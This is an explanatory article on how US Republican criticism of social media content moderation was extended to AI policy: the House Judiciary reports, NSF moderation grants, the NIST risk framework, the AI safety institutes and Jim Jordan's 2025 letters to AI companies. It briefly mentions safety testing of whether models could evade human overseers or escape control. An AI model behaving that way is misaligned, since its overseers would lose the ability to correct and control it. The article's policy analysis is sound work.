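# How the backlash against content moderation reached AI safety and trust policy

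## Background: moderating posts and governing AI models

In content moderation, a platform decides which of its users' posts to remove, label or show to fewer people. From about 2022, Republicans in the United States and their allies described much of this work, and the academic study of misinformation that developed alongside it, as government-backed censorship. From 2024 they made the same accusation about the governance of artificial intelligence (AI). Their targets included a voluntary risk guide from a federal standards agency, the content rules that AI companies write for their own chatbots, the government institutes that test advanced models, and foreign regulators.

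Moderating posts and governing AI models are different tasks. A chatbot's answer is not a citizen's opinion, and an engineer can check whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent without judging anyone's politics. But the two fields shared a vocabulary, and in some governments the same office handled both, so critics could apply an argument developed for Facebook and Twitter to AI with few changes.

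### Moderators, trust and safety teams, misinformation researchers

*Trust & Safety Fundamentals*, a curriculum from the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), defines content moderation as reviewing what users post against the platform's own policies. People, software or both do the reviewing. Much of what moderators remove, such as spam, nudity and insults, is legal in the United States. The First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts the government, while a private company may set its own rules. Much of the later dispute is about whether a given removal was really the company's own choice.

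"Trust and safety" is the broader name for the teams and rules that deal with abuse, fraud and harmful content on a service. In *I Tend to Run to Problems That People Run Away From*, Shulruff and Menking (2026) drew on interviews with 47 people who do this work and stress that most people in the profession are not content moderators. Some work for online marketplaces or dating apps, others on smart-home devices and location trackers. AI companies also have these teams, which decide what a chatbot should refuse to do and try to identify customers who use it to run scams.

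Misinformation researchers mostly work at universities rather than at the companies. During the 2024 US election, a team at the University of Washington tracked a claim that hundreds of illegal voters had registered at a single address in Washington state. The address belonged to a homeless services organisation. According to InvestigateWest's *The University of Washington is trying to weather a storm of setbacks*, the team was more interested in how influencers and algorithms spread such a claim, and how people misread the bit of truth in it, than in checking it.

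The field's terms have also caused trouble. *Performance of Large Language Models in the Cognitive Analysis of Misinformation* makes the usual distinctions between misinformation (false content shared without intent to deceive), disinformation (false content shared in order to deceive) and malinformation (genuine information taken out of context to do harm). Malinformation is true, or at least starts out true. But according to the Election Integrity Partnership, a research coalition that worked with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal body that protects election systems, CISA counted malinformation among the threats in its remit. Critics therefore had a factual basis for saying that a federal agency had an official interest in some accurate statements.

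Researchers also disagree about what counts as misinformation, and some of their work supports the complaint that the word is vague. *Online COVID-19 Misinformation and Infodemic Governance During the Peak Pandemic Period*, a review of 100 studies, found that the studies did not use consistent definitions. In *Disagreement as a way to study misinformation and its effects*, Hodel and West (2025), who work at the University of Washington's centre for misinformation research, argued that polarisation and lost trust can arise without misinformation, so the concept is too narrow to account for the harms people blame on it.

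### The censorship charge before 2024

Type Investigations' *How ideas of a vast censorship network moved from the online fringe* (2026), a joint project with MIT Technology Review, traces the charge of censorship to 2016, when an anonymous former Facebook employee claimed that the site suppressed conservative news in its "trending topics" box. Facebook denied the claim but dismissed the box's human editors. After Russian influence operations around the 2016 presidential election, platforms tightened their rules against foreign disinformation and in the process banned some American conservatives. The communications scholar Dannagal Young told the reporters that part of the difficulty was how well Russian propagandists had imitated ordinary American posts.

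The Covid-19 pandemic hardened the grievance over content moderation. Facebook, Twitter and YouTube decided which claims counted as false, including some about where the virus came from, sometimes with encouragement from parts of the federal government. In January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, the large platforms banned Donald Trump. In April 2022 the Biden administration announced a Disinformation Governance Board inside the Department of Homeland Security. Its name was easy to attack, and the administration gave very little detail on what the board would do. Its head, Nina Jankowicz, resigned within three weeks, citing threats and personal attacks, and the board never met.

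The phrase "censorship-industrial complex" caught on in February 2023 through an article in the conservative outlet The Federalist. On 9 March 2023 Representative Jim Jordan, an Ohio Republican, called a hearing on the "Twitter Files", internal documents that Twitter's new owner, Elon Musk, had given to the journalists Matt Taibbi and Michael Shellenberger. Type Investigations collected nearly 30,000 posts about the idea from September 2011 to March 2026 and found that they peaked in the month of that hearing. The count is rough because X, as Twitter is now called, caps search results. The reporters regard the idea as a conspiracy theory, though they concede that platforms "sometimes went too far". Jordan's subcommittee also sent universities letters about disinformation research, ProPublica reported, and then issued subpoenas.

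Critics charge that US officials, who may not ban a lawful opinion, can instead press the platform that carries it to take it down, a practice known as jawboning. In their account, researchers with federal grants identify the offending posts and the platforms delete them, so no official signs an order that a court could strike down. Their main example was the Election Integrity Partnership, which Stanford, the University of Washington and two other organisations set up in 2020. The partnership said its purpose was to enable "real-time information exchange" among election officials, government agencies, platforms and researchers. In November 2023 the House Judiciary Committee published a report on how the government had, in the words of its title, "Partnered with Universities to Censor Americans' Free Speech". John Solomon, a conservative journalist, told Type Investigations that the censorship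 "happened". He says he was using the phrase "censorship-industrial complex" by 2021.

The researchers' main reply is that they could not remove anything. Critics said the Election Integrity Partnership had censored 22 million tweets. According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Background on the SIO’s Projects on Social Media*, the partnership analysed 22 million tweets and identified 2,890 as possible violations of Twitter's own rules, and Twitter decided what to do about them. The partnership adds that its work with CISA began under an agency head whom Trump had appointed, that its own analysts found 79% of the incidents it studied, and that it invited both national party committees to send in reports. (The Democrats sent four; the Republicans did not answer.) A CISA adviser told PolitiFact that the agency "does not censor speech, period". Enforcement did fall more heavily on the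 right. *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) examines X's Community Notes, where a flag requires agreement among users of differing views and no professional fact-checker is involved. Users flagged 2.3 times as many Republican posts as Democratic ones. That makes it hard to infer bias from lopsided numbers alone, though it cannot show that platforms applied their rules evenly in 2020. The researchers' reply is strong against the claim that academics deleted posts but weaker against the claim about pressure, because a company can make its own decision and still take the White House's anger into account.

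### Three activities under one word

By 2024 "censorship" covered at least three different activities, and the arguments that fit one of them often fit the others badly.

The plainest case is removing other people's posts. The House Judiciary Committee's *Weaponization Committee Exposes the Biden White House Censorship Regime in New Report* (2024) announced findings that White House officials had spent months pressing Facebook, Google and Amazon over books, videos and posts. According to the committee, Facebook, YouTube and Amazon had changed their moderation policies in response by the end of 2021. If that account is right, some people lost part of their audience because officials objected to what they had said or written. Whether such pressure breaks the law is a separate question. The Supreme Court dismissed the best-known lawsuit about it in 2024.

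Critics also object to using AI to find posts, a step that comes before removing them. Harriet Hageman, in *Reining in the censorship industrial complex in the age of AI*, cites a February 2024 report from the subcommittee on which she sat as a Wyoming Republican. In it, the subcommittee attacked the National Science Foundation, which funds much of US academic research, for multi-million-dollar grants to university and non-profit teams building tools that detect misinformation. The subcommittee called them "AI-powered censorship and propaganda tools". A detector doesn't delete posts by itself, and researchers can use the same software just to count them. But it does make removal much easier, and critics worried that a government that had to argue over posts one at a time could, with a good enough classifier, have a platform remove a whole line of opinion.

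Companies also shape what their own AI models say. In February 2024 Google's Gemini produced pictures of racially diverse German soldiers from the Second World War, because Google had tuned it to show a range of people. Critics complained that Google had built its politics into a product that millions of people would consult, not that it had removed users' posts. In December 2024 the House subcommittee extended its censorship case to government influence over how companies shape their models' output.

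To judge that complaint one needs to know how a developer shapes a model's answers at all. Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether someone stole the 2020 US presidential election. Four things bear on the reply:

- **Training data.** The model first learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. The developer chooses and filters that collection. If it holds many court rulings and news reports on the election and few forum threads, the model's default answer will lean accordingly.
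- **Feedback training.** People, or another model, then compare pairs of answers and mark the better one, and further training makes answers of the preferred kind more likely. The raters work from guidelines, and somebody had to decide whether those guidelines favour a flat "no", a summary of the evidence or a polite refusal.
- **Written rules.** The developer can place standing instructions in front of every conversation, which the user normally does not see, and can also train the model on a longer document of principles. A line asking for balance on contested questions will change the answer, and so will a view about which questions count as contested.
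- **Output filters.** A separate program can check the request or the finished answer and block it. Some companies have simply blocked election questions this way.

AI models have no neutral default. Without feedback training or rules, a model still carries whatever slant its training documents had, and it will also explain how to make a pipe bomb. The same training and rules that prevent such explanations also determine how the model talks about elections.

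### NIST and the AI safety institutes

Governments entered this area mostly through guidance and testing. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Commerce Department, develops measurements and technical standards but does not regulate AI companies. It wrote the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) under a 2020 act of Congress. NIST (2023) describes the framework as voluntary and meant for organisations of any size or sector. According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page, drafting took 18 months and more than 240 organisations contributed.

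The framework sorts the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A bank that wants software to screen loan applications would name the people responsible for it (govern), set out where it will operate and whom it could hurt (map), test how often it errs and for which applicants (measure), then fix the faults, limit its use or drop the product (manage). NIST lists safety, security and fairness "with harmful biases managed" among the qualities of a trustworthy system. In July 2024 it added the Generative AI Profile, a companion for systems that produce text, images or sound. A year later the White House, in its AI Action Plan, told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework.

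An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and develops methods for testing them. Britain opened the first on 2 November 2023. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* described the institute's job as examining new models before and after release, so that developers were not "marking their own homework". The United States set up its counterpart inside NIST. The British institute had no power to block a model's release. The Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* noted at the time that it was not a regulator and would not make government policy.

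### Two senses of "AI safety"

People use "AI safety" for two kinds of work. One is preventing harmful or biased content, such as racial slurs, false polling dates or hiring advice that discriminates against women. The other is preventing dangerous capabilities or loss of control, which means finding out whether a model could help a novice make a pathogen or break into a power grid, and whether it might evade its human overseers.

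Someone who thinks Facebook should have left vaccine sceptics alone can consistently support the pathogen test. The test measures what a model can do, and its result doesn't affect anyone's freedom to express a lawful opinion. Governments have acted on this difference. According to Longterm Wiki, when Britain renamed its AI body the AI Security Institute in February 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, shifted its emphasis from bias and misinformation to cyberattacks, fraud and AI-enabled bioweapons.

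Before then, one office often did both for practical reasons. Both kinds of test need access to the model, a large set of prompts, a way to score the answers and people who are good at getting round safeguards, and developers fix both kinds of fault with the same training and filters. The British institute's launch announcement named risks ranging from "bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI in a single sentence. On 26 July 2024, NIST issued both the final Generative AI Profile and draft guidance on the misuse of powerful models (Akin Gump, *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources*, 2024). The earlier draft of the Profile that NIST (2024) put out for comment listed help with chemical and biological weapons among the same twelve risks as bias and "information integrity".

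Some work is still hard to classify as either content moderation or AI governance. The renamed AI Security Institute still studies "human influence", or how AI systems could sway people's views and reduce their autonomy. By most definitions, the ability to change large numbers of voters' minds is a dangerous capability for a model to have. But to measure it, a government office has to run experiments on political persuasion, and a critic who distrusted the Disinformation Governance Board has some reason to ask what the office will do with the findings.

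## The House Judiciary Committee's case that AI policy is censorship

The House Judiciary Committee, chaired by Republican Jim Jordan, made a detailed case that AI policy is censorship in two staff reports in 2024. The February report attacked science grants for moderation tools. The December report covered most of the Biden administration's actions on AI, including its arrangements for testing models before release. Jordan's staff produced both reports with the Select Subcommittee on the Weaponization of the Federal Government, which House Republicans had created in January 2023 and Jordan also chaired.

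### Science grants for moderation tools

Jordan presented the findings about the National Science Foundation (NSF) at a session on "artificial intelligence and censorship" on 6 February 2024, the day the report came out. In the transcript, the House Judiciary Committee's *Hearing on the Weaponization of the Federal Government* (2024), he quotes from applications and slides that researchers had sent to the NSF.

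The most awkward example for the researchers came from a University of Michigan team seeking funding for a tool called WiseDex. In its own words, the team offered to help the people who write platforms' content rules "by externalizing the difficult responsibility of censorship", meaning that someone outside the company would make the hard decisions. According to Jordan, other NSF-funded disinformation researchers also described their work as censorship in their slides.

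A tool of this kind usually starts from a claim that somebody has already judged false. Software searches for posts that repeat the claim, including in paraphrases and images, and sends them to the platform's moderators with a score. Moderators who used to wait for complaints could then act on thousands of posts at once. Another proposal stated that "reactive content moderation is too slow and ineffective". Jordan saw this as the central issue and warned that software that can censor "in real time and at scale should scare us all".

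The Michigan pitch only partly supports Jordan. The customers it describes are private platforms, which would apply their own rules, and nothing in the passage gives the NSF any say in which posts are removed. But whoever draws up the list of false claims has considerable influence over what the software finds, and a federal agency was paying to make that list easier to enforce.

Some of Jordan's other examples are weaker. One proposal described military families, older adults and rural and indigenous communities as needing help against misinformation. Another concerned Americans who hold the Bible and the Constitution sacred and would rather read primary sources than rely on expert consensus. Jordan told the hearing that such people were "the problem, according to the National Science Foundation", but applicants wrote those descriptions. The NSF is responsible for funding the work, which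 doesn't mean it shares the applicants' opinions, though the people described might reasonably resent both the opinions and the funding.

The subcommittee's report, as quoted by Hageman, also accused the NSF of a "years-long, intentional effort" to hide its role. Jordan said that NSF staff had tracked critical press coverage, planned a media strategy and considered blacklisting conservative outlets. The subcommittee subpoenaed the agency within hours of the report's publication, according to the Washington Examiner's *House weaponization panel subpoenas National Science Foundation over misinformation research* (2024). In a covering letter, Jordan complained that the NSF had not handed over "the highest priority documents".

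In reply, Democrats mostly discussed Jordan's conduct. Stacey Plaskett, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, noted that this was its sixth hearing under the same title and spent much of her opening statement on Donald Trump's plans for a second term. Three Democrats on the House Science Committee answered more directly in a joint statement, *Ranking Members Lofgren, Foushee, and Stevens React to Republican Judiciary Committee Targeting* (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, 2024). They said that their committee, not Jordan's, had jurisdiction over the NSF, that foreign governments were aiming disinformation at Americans, and that researchers, including students, had faced intimidation from Jordan's committee and death threats from online mobs. The threats are serious, but they don't explain why a grant applicant would offer to take over a company's "responsibility of censorship", and the statement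 did not address that document.

At the hearing, Republican Thomas Massie of Kentucky had already begun to extend the criticism to AI policy. He entered into the record a bill to stop federal spending on disinformation research grants and President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. The order covered many subjects besides speech, from biological weapons to immigration rules for engineers. Ten months after the hearing, the subcommittee's staff explicitly connected the two texts.

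### "AI-powered censorship" and "Censored AI"

The subcommittee published *Censorship's Next Frontier* on 18 December 2024, about two weeks before the subcommittee expired with the old Congress. *Censorship's Next Frontier* describes two threats. The first, "AI-powered censorship", is the subject of the February report, in which governments and platforms use AI to find and suppress what people post. The second, "censored AI", was the newer idea that officials press developers to build models that withhold or slant some lawful answers. Hageman treats the two as parts of one programme, in which Americans are "forced to fund" the censorship tools while the government also seeks control of the technology.

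The two threats differ in how easily the people affected could notice them. If a man posts that a vaccine injured him, and the platform deletes the post after a classifier finds it, he can see that it is gone. He can then complain, publish it elsewhere or go to court. But a student who asks a chatbot for the case against vaccine mandates, and gets two thin paragraphs and a suggestion to consult a doctor, can't tell whether the answer is thin because the arguments are weak, because the company was cautious, or because an official once pressured the company. Almost no outsider would notice if officials did interfere at that stage, which is a good reason to worry about it but would also make evidence hard to find.

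But "censored" implies that an uncensored version exists, and no model has a neutral default. A company that shapes its model's answers on its own, even foolishly, is exercising its own freedom. Google's 2024 image failure did not show that an official had asked for the result. So the charge of "Censored AI" depends almost entirely on proof that the government was responsible for the company's choice.

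The February hearing had shown how hard it is even to establish what a model will and won't do. Conservatives had complained since early 2023 that ChatGPT would write a poem praising Joe Biden but refuse to write one praising Trump. Plaskett submitted twelve ChatGPT poems, each written in response to a request for a poem on how a member of Congress was "the best politician in the country". One was about Plaskett, and the other eleven were about Republicans on the subcommittee, including Jordan and Hageman. The poems show that this version of the model had no general rule against praising Republicans, but they are no better a test of political slant than a single refusal. They also don't disprove the earlier complaint, because developers change their models often and a refusal can depend on a name or a word in the request.

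### What officials did to the platforms

The December argument has four premises. Officials had already coerced social media companies. They were now asking AI companies to deal with "harmful bias" and "misinformation", terms loose enough to cover lawful opinions. The requests were officially voluntary, but companies that fear their regulators treat a request as an order. Early access to new models would make the government a gatekeeper for what the public could use.

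The premise about the platforms, which the House Judiciary Committee had already argued in its May 2024 report, is the best documented. At the February hearing, Jordan named two White House officials, Andy Slavitt and Rob Flaherty, who had told Facebook to take down posts they disagreed with. The White House also wanted Facebook to remove true information and, once, a meme. It asked YouTube why the company wasn't removing more "borderline content", meaning videos that didn't break YouTube's rules. An Amazon employee wondered in an internal email whether the administration was "asking us to remove books" or cared more about search results.

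Jordan also said the companies gave way because they needed good relations with the White House when it made policy decisions that affected them. This is plausible, and a letter that Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, sent Jordan in August 2024 gives it some support. Zuckerberg wrote that senior officials had "repeatedly pressured" the company for months over Covid-19 posts, including humour and satire, but that the decisions to remove posts had been the company's own.

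The premise doesn't carry over to AI by itself. Angry messages from White House aides about vaccine posts are evidence about those aides and those posts, while the December report was largely about other people, such as the measurement scientists at NIST, and other companies. In a report on CISA, the Senate Commerce Committee also argued from social media to AI, but it gave a better reason for connecting them. Congress had created CISA with wide support from both parties to protect national security, and in the committee's account the Biden administration then turned it into "an unaccountable censorship agency". The committee warned legislators who were considering new AI agencies to keep that history in mind. This argument is about how an agency's mission grows, so it doesn't require anyone at a new AI body to have done anything wrong yet. It also applies to a body with a narrow security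 remit, because CISA had one.

### "Harmful bias" and "misinformation"

The complaint about vague terms has a fair amount of merit. NIST's framework asks for fairness "with harmful biases managed", but a developer can't tell from that phrase whether a chatbot has a harmful bias if it describes one party's tax plan more warmly than the other's. "Misinformation" is just as vague, since researchers who study it don't share a definition. A cautious company lawyer who reads such terms will probably advise the engineers to avoid the whole subject, and lawful opinions will disappear from the model's answers even though no official singled any of them out.

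In much of NIST's work, though, "bias" means an error that can be measured. When the agency tested face-recognition software in 2019, during Trump's first term, it found that many of the programs wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. A false match can get the wrong person arrested. Engineers can reduce that error without taking a political position. The same is true of bias in software that rejects loan applications, and American law banned racial discrimination in lending long before anyone wrote an AI framework.

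The objection to vagueness is sound for open-ended answers on contested subjects, but it mostly doesn't hold for systems with a measurable error rate. NIST could have separated the two cases in its guidance, but it used the same terms for both. The staff of Jordan's committee didn't distinguish them either and treated all of those terms as suspect.

### Voluntary guidance and the fear of regulators

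In July 2023 seven AI companies signed voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to have their models tested before release, share information about risks with the government and prioritize research on "societal risks", including harmful bias and discrimination. Nine more companies signed over the following year. The commitments were to last until regulations covering much the same subjects took effect, so the companies had notice that regulation might follow. In October 2023 Biden's executive order used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute, to require developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government.

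From the point of view of a company's legal department, the committee has a reasonable case, because an official who asks for voluntary action has some leverage while colleagues are drafting a rule on the same subject.

This reasoning has no clear limit, because nearly every agency that publishes advice has some power over its readers or belongs to a government that does. If a company's general nervousness were enough to turn advice into coercion, a pamphlet on safe food storage would be coercive too. Coercion has to involve something more specific, such as a request about particular speech together with a reason to expect punishment for refusing it. The compulsory part of Biden's order doesn't fit that description well. It covered models that might help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, or escape human control, and did not address their political answers.

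Companies also had their own motives. A bank that buys a chatbot wants some assurance that it won't insult customers or break lending law, and a recognised framework is a cheap way for the seller to provide it. Elon Musk's company xAI never signed the White House commitments and went on releasing models. This shows that a developer could decline, though xAI's owner is unusually combative and other firms may not have felt free to do the same.

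### Early access and the AI Safety Institute

The staff also extended their argument to the bodies that test AI models for danger. Their timeline of what they regarded as the administration's coercion of AI companies included the US AI Safety Institute, its consortium, its testing agreements with developers and the international network it belonged to.

The institute gathered more than 200 companies, universities and other organisations into a consortium in February 2024, three months after the administration announced the institute's creation, to help develop guidelines and tests. On 29 August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to receive their major new models before and after release, study the risks and suggest safety improvements. In November 2024 it hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco, with members from Europe,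 Asia, Africa and elsewhere.

The word "gatekeeper" fits the August agreements better than the rest. An official with early access sees a model while the company can still change it and before journalists or rival researchers know what it could do. If the official suggests an improvement, the public may never learn of the suggestion, whereas a platform's users could at least notice that a post had been removed.

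Yet the institute had no power to stop a release. It could offer comments, and a company could ignore them. To argue that those comments could block a release, the committee again has to claim that companies treat any federal request as an order. Its objection to early access is therefore no stronger than its objection to voluntary guidance.

The institute's published work also suggests that its focus was not political speech. The US and British institutes published their joint evaluation of OpenAI's o1 model on the same day that the subcommittee released its report. They tested whether the model could help with cyberattacks, with biological research that might be misused, and with software and AI development, and none of the tests concerned anyone's opinions.

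The committee's staff had some reason to think the institute's work was related to speech. The institute belonged to the agency that had written the guidance on bias and "information integrity". The international network also took up the risks of synthetic content (text, images and sound generated by AI), and its members and their funders committed more than $11 million to research on the subject. Work on how to label a fake recording of a politician raises issues similar to those in the earlier disputes over political posts.

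Still, a timeline of agreements and meetings shows only that the institute was close to the companies. To show coercion, the staff would need a case in which someone at the institute asked a developer to change a lawful answer, and some sign that the developer feared the consequences of refusing. Without such a case, a test of whether a model would help with pathogens is in the timeline only because of who ran it and when.

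### Four recommendations to Congress

The staff ended with four recommendations. The federal government should stay out of private companies' decisions about algorithms and training data when the aim is to address supposed misinformation or bias, and should not condition federal funds on a company's policies about its models' output. It should not fund censorship-related research, in which the staff included research into bias or "societal risk". It should not work with foreign governments on AI rules that could restrict lawful speech. Congress should avoid needless AI regulation that would give officials leverage over the companies.

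The main attraction of a bar on conditional funding is that it would protect developers from officials of either party. It would also have caused difficulties for the next administration. In July 2025 President Trump issued an order to stop federal agencies from buying AI systems that were not "free from top-down ideological bias". Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote to Alphabet the same day that the order was unconstitutional and that the government should not use its purchasing power to press companies into "certain political viewpoints". In the same letter Markey accused Republicans of making broad and mistaken claims about censorship by platforms, but he was defending much the same rule that Jordan's staff had proposed seven months before.

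The research ban is the hardest of the four to reconcile with the committee's own complaint. Anyone who wants to show that chatbots lean to the left has to measure their bias, and under this rule a university could not use federal money to do it. Nor could it use that money to study whether a face-recognition program misidentifies black suspects. The term "societal risk" covers even more. The committee was presumably targeting the language of the 2023 White House commitments, where the phrase appears alongside discrimination and privacy. But an AI system that helped someone start an epidemic would also be a societal risk in the ordinary sense, and an official who wanted to cut funding for research on that danger could cite the recommendation.

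International testing would face a similar problem. If the American and British institutes agree on how to measure whether a model can break into a computer network, a critic could call that foreign collaboration on AI regulation, even though it involves no lawful speech. Congress could avoid most of these problems by limiting the bans to requests about lawful expression.

### The letters of 13 March 2025

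On 13 March 2025, with Trump back in office, Jordan wrote to 16 companies to request their records: Adobe, Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI.

The sixteen companies that received letters were exactly those that had signed the Biden White House's voluntary commitments. They had a known agreement to examine, which makes the selection more principled than it might appear from a list that includes a maker of photo-editing software and a chipmaker. The selection also left out xAI, the company of Elon Musk, who was then working for Trump.

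MacTech's *House Judiciary Committee chairman wants info about potential censorship pressure on AI* (2025) quotes the letter to Apple and notes that the other letters are much the same. Jordan asked for all documents and communications from 1 January 2020 to 20 January 2025 about the "moderation, deletion, suppression, restriction, or reduced circulation" of content. The request also covered the inputs and outputs of AI models, as well as training datasets, algorithms, systems and products. The period ends on the day Biden left office, but it also includes the last year of Trump's first term and begins nearly three years before ChatGPT was released.

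In the letter, Jordan describes the subject as "the content moderation of your AI models", applying a term used for Facebook posts to the training of chatbots. Read literally, the request makes no exception for dangerous material. If a company had emailed a federal laboratory about removing instructions for growing a virus from its training data, those emails would count as records of "deletion" or "restriction", as would any emails about elections. A company that wanted to cooperate would have to hand over both, and its staff might then hesitate to ask the government for advice on biosecurity.

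Jordan sent the sixteen companies letters on 13 March 2025, but press reports disagreed about whether they were subpoenas, which are legally binding demands. Engadget's *House GOP subpoenas tech companies over AI 'censorship pressure' from Biden administration* called them subpoenas. MacTech, however, quotes the words "we write to request", and the Benton Institute's *Chairman Jordan Seeks Documents About Biden-Harris Censorship Pressure on Artificial Intelligence Companies* reproduces the committee's announcement, which says Jordan sent "letters". The House Judiciary Committee's list of its correspondence, *Letters*, marks its demands of 26 February and 6 March "Subpoena" but does not use that label for any of the sixteen entries for 13 March.

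The mistake is easy to understand because five of the sixteen companies had received real subpoenas about two weeks earlier. The House Judiciary Committee's *Chairman Jordan Subpoenas Big Tech for Information on Foreign Censorship* (2025) announced those subpoenas, but they concerned foreign speech rules. Alphabet had received another on 6 March about its dealings with the Biden administration.

The difference matters legally because a company may decline a letter, while the House can hold in contempt anyone who defies a subpoena. It is also somewhat awkward for the committee's theory. Jordan's letters were voluntary requests, but he had just shown that he was willing to issue subpoenas, and by the reasoning of the December report a company would hardly feel free to refuse. The committee could reasonably answer that Congress needs documents to oversee the executive branch, and that a request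 for old emails doesn't tell a company what its chatbot may say. But that answer depends on what the official asked for and what threat stood behind the request, and NIST and the AI Safety Institute should be judged on the same grounds.

Three months after the subcommittee's staff accused the administration of trying to control AI in order to suppress speech, Jordan was still asking the companies about the "nature and extent" of their contacts with the administration. Investigators often publish an interim theory and then seek more records, which is not improper. But his questions suggest that the case about AI still lacked the kind of internal emails that made the case about Facebook and Amazon strong.

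### What came of the inquiry

The committee's later work on censorship was mainly about other subjects. The House Judiciary Committee's *How GARM's Advertising Cartel Helped Corporations Collude with Foreign Governments* (2025), published in June, accused an advertisers' alliance of working with foreign governments to silence American speech. The committee's *New Report Exposes European Commission Decade-Long Campaign to Censor American Speech* (2026) announced a February report on the European Commission and the large social media platforms, for which the committee had obtained internal company documents by subpoena. Neither report was about what the sixteen AI companies had sent back.

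The committee's list of correspondence has no follow-up on the AI inquiry either, at least up to 22 July 2026. Jordan wrote to OpenAI and xAI in March 2026, but those letters restated subpoenas about foreign officials, according to the House Judiciary Committee's *Chairman Jordan Probes EU Bureaucrats Hiding Efforts to Censor American Speech* (2026). The same list includes contempt threats in 2026 against the heads of ActBlue, a Democratic fundraising platform, and the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights group, but none against an AI company over the letters of March 2025.

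This silence is weak evidence, because the companies may have found little, sent little, or sent a great deal that committee staff have not used. The party that won the House majority in November 2026 will control the committee from January 2027, and the new chair will decide whether to publish any replies, pursue the companies for more, or let the inquiry lapse.

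## The order to remove misinformation from the NIST risk framework

On 23 July 2025, four months after Jordan wrote to the sixteen AI companies, the White House made a similar complaint about the wording of federal guidance, which it had the authority to change. Its AI Action Plan told the Commerce Department to have NIST revise the AI RMF and "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change".

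The *2025 AI Action Plan* (archived by AGORA, 2025) gives the reason for the instruction. The White House expected AI to affect how Americans educate their children, do their jobs and follow the media, so it wanted developers to build AI "with freedom of speech and expression in mind" and government policy not to interfere with that aim. It also wanted the AI that agencies buy to reflect truth "rather than social engineering agendas". Under the same heading, it proposed a procurement rule against ideological bias and said the government should test Chinese models for Communist Party talking points. The plan did not identify any passage in the framework that had restricted anyone's speech.

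### How organisations use the framework

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) lists results that an organisation should be able to show. It groups them under four functions, govern, map, measure and manage, which break down into 19 categories and 72 subcategories. A typical subcategory, under "measure", is that someone has shown the system to be "valid and reliable" and has written down where the test results may not hold.

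Suppose a newspaper publisher wants to offer its readers a chatbot that answers questions about the news. Under "govern", the publisher makes an executive responsible for the chatbot and decides how to shut it down. Under "map", it records who will use the chatbot, which outside company supplies the model and what could go wrong, and then makes an initial decision about whether to build it. Under "measure", it tests the chatbot and notes any risks it cannot measure. Under "manage", it ranks the risks and decides whether to reduce each one, transfer it (to an insurer, say), avoid it or accept it.

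NIST advises organisations to stop developing and deploying an AI system when severe harm is already happening or a catastrophe is possible. Otherwise it sets no threshold, and the publisher decides how many wrong answers to tolerate. NIST gives more detailed advice in companion documents, including an online playbook and "profiles" that adapt the framework to one technology or industry. The Generative AI Profile alone has 212 suggested actions.

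Editing voluntary guidance changes the list of risks that a compliance team works through, though it doesn't make anything legal or illegal. A risk on that list tends to get a test, a budget and a person responsible for it. If a risk isn't listed, someone at the company has to think of it before it gets any attention.

Some users are also less free to ignore the framework than the word "voluntary" suggests. In slides for a 2026 standards conference, Schlenoff, a NIST official, described plans to help federal agencies use the framework to carry out the White House budget office's instructions on AI. NIST has also encouraged standards bodies to incorporate the framework into international standards, which companies outside the United States may then adopt, although the OECD's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), an entry in a catalogue of national AI policies, describes it as non-binding.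 In a 2025 comment to the White House, which Schlenoff quotes, IBM said it was "imperative" for American AI diplomacy to keep using the framework.

State law can give the framework more force. An unsigned web guide, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)*, lists Colorado, Texas and Virginia as states with a "safe harbor", a rule that protects a company from some penalties if it follows the framework. The guide is a weak source and probably wrong about Virginia, where the governor vetoed the main AI bill in March 2025. Colorado's AI act, as passed in 2024, offered a defence to a company that found and fixed its own violation and otherwise complied with the latest version of the framework or a comparable standard. Texas passed a similar defence in 2025, but its law refers to the most recent version of the Generative AI Profile.

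That wording lets NIST change what counts as compliance in Texas without a vote in the Texas legislature, so changing a few words in federal guidance can affect a case in state court. The effect is limited because a company there may choose another recognised framework.

### Where the words occur

As soon as the plan came out, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) pointed out that the AI RMF "does not specifically mention misinformation or disinformation". A search of the 2023 text confirms this. The misinformation passages are in NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), better known by its subtitle, the Generative AI Profile.

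| Subject | AI RMF 1.0 (2023) | Generative AI Profile (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation and disinformation | No mention | Two introductory passages, the section on "information integrity", three of the 212 suggested actions and the title of at least one reference |
| Diversity, equity and inclusion | A category on workforce diversity, several calls for diverse teams, and "equity" as part of fairness | Calls for diverse teams in risk assessment and testing; no use of the word "equity" |
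| Climate change | No mention; one subcategory on environmental impact | No mention; a section on energy use and carbon emissions, with related actions |

Diversity is the only one of the three subjects that the framework names. In the Govern 3 category, NIST asks organisations to give priority to "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility processes" when they manage AI risks. It also calls for a team with varied demographics, disciplines and experience to inform decisions about those risks. The framework lists diversity specialists among the people who might help design a system, but it sets no hiring quotas.

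Cutting the whole Govern 3 category would remove too much, because it also contains a subcategory on human oversight, in which NIST asks organisations to define what people do and what the AI system does. A search for the word "diversity" would also wrongly flag a passage in the Profile that has nothing to do with hiring, where NIST warns that generated text and images can become too uniform.

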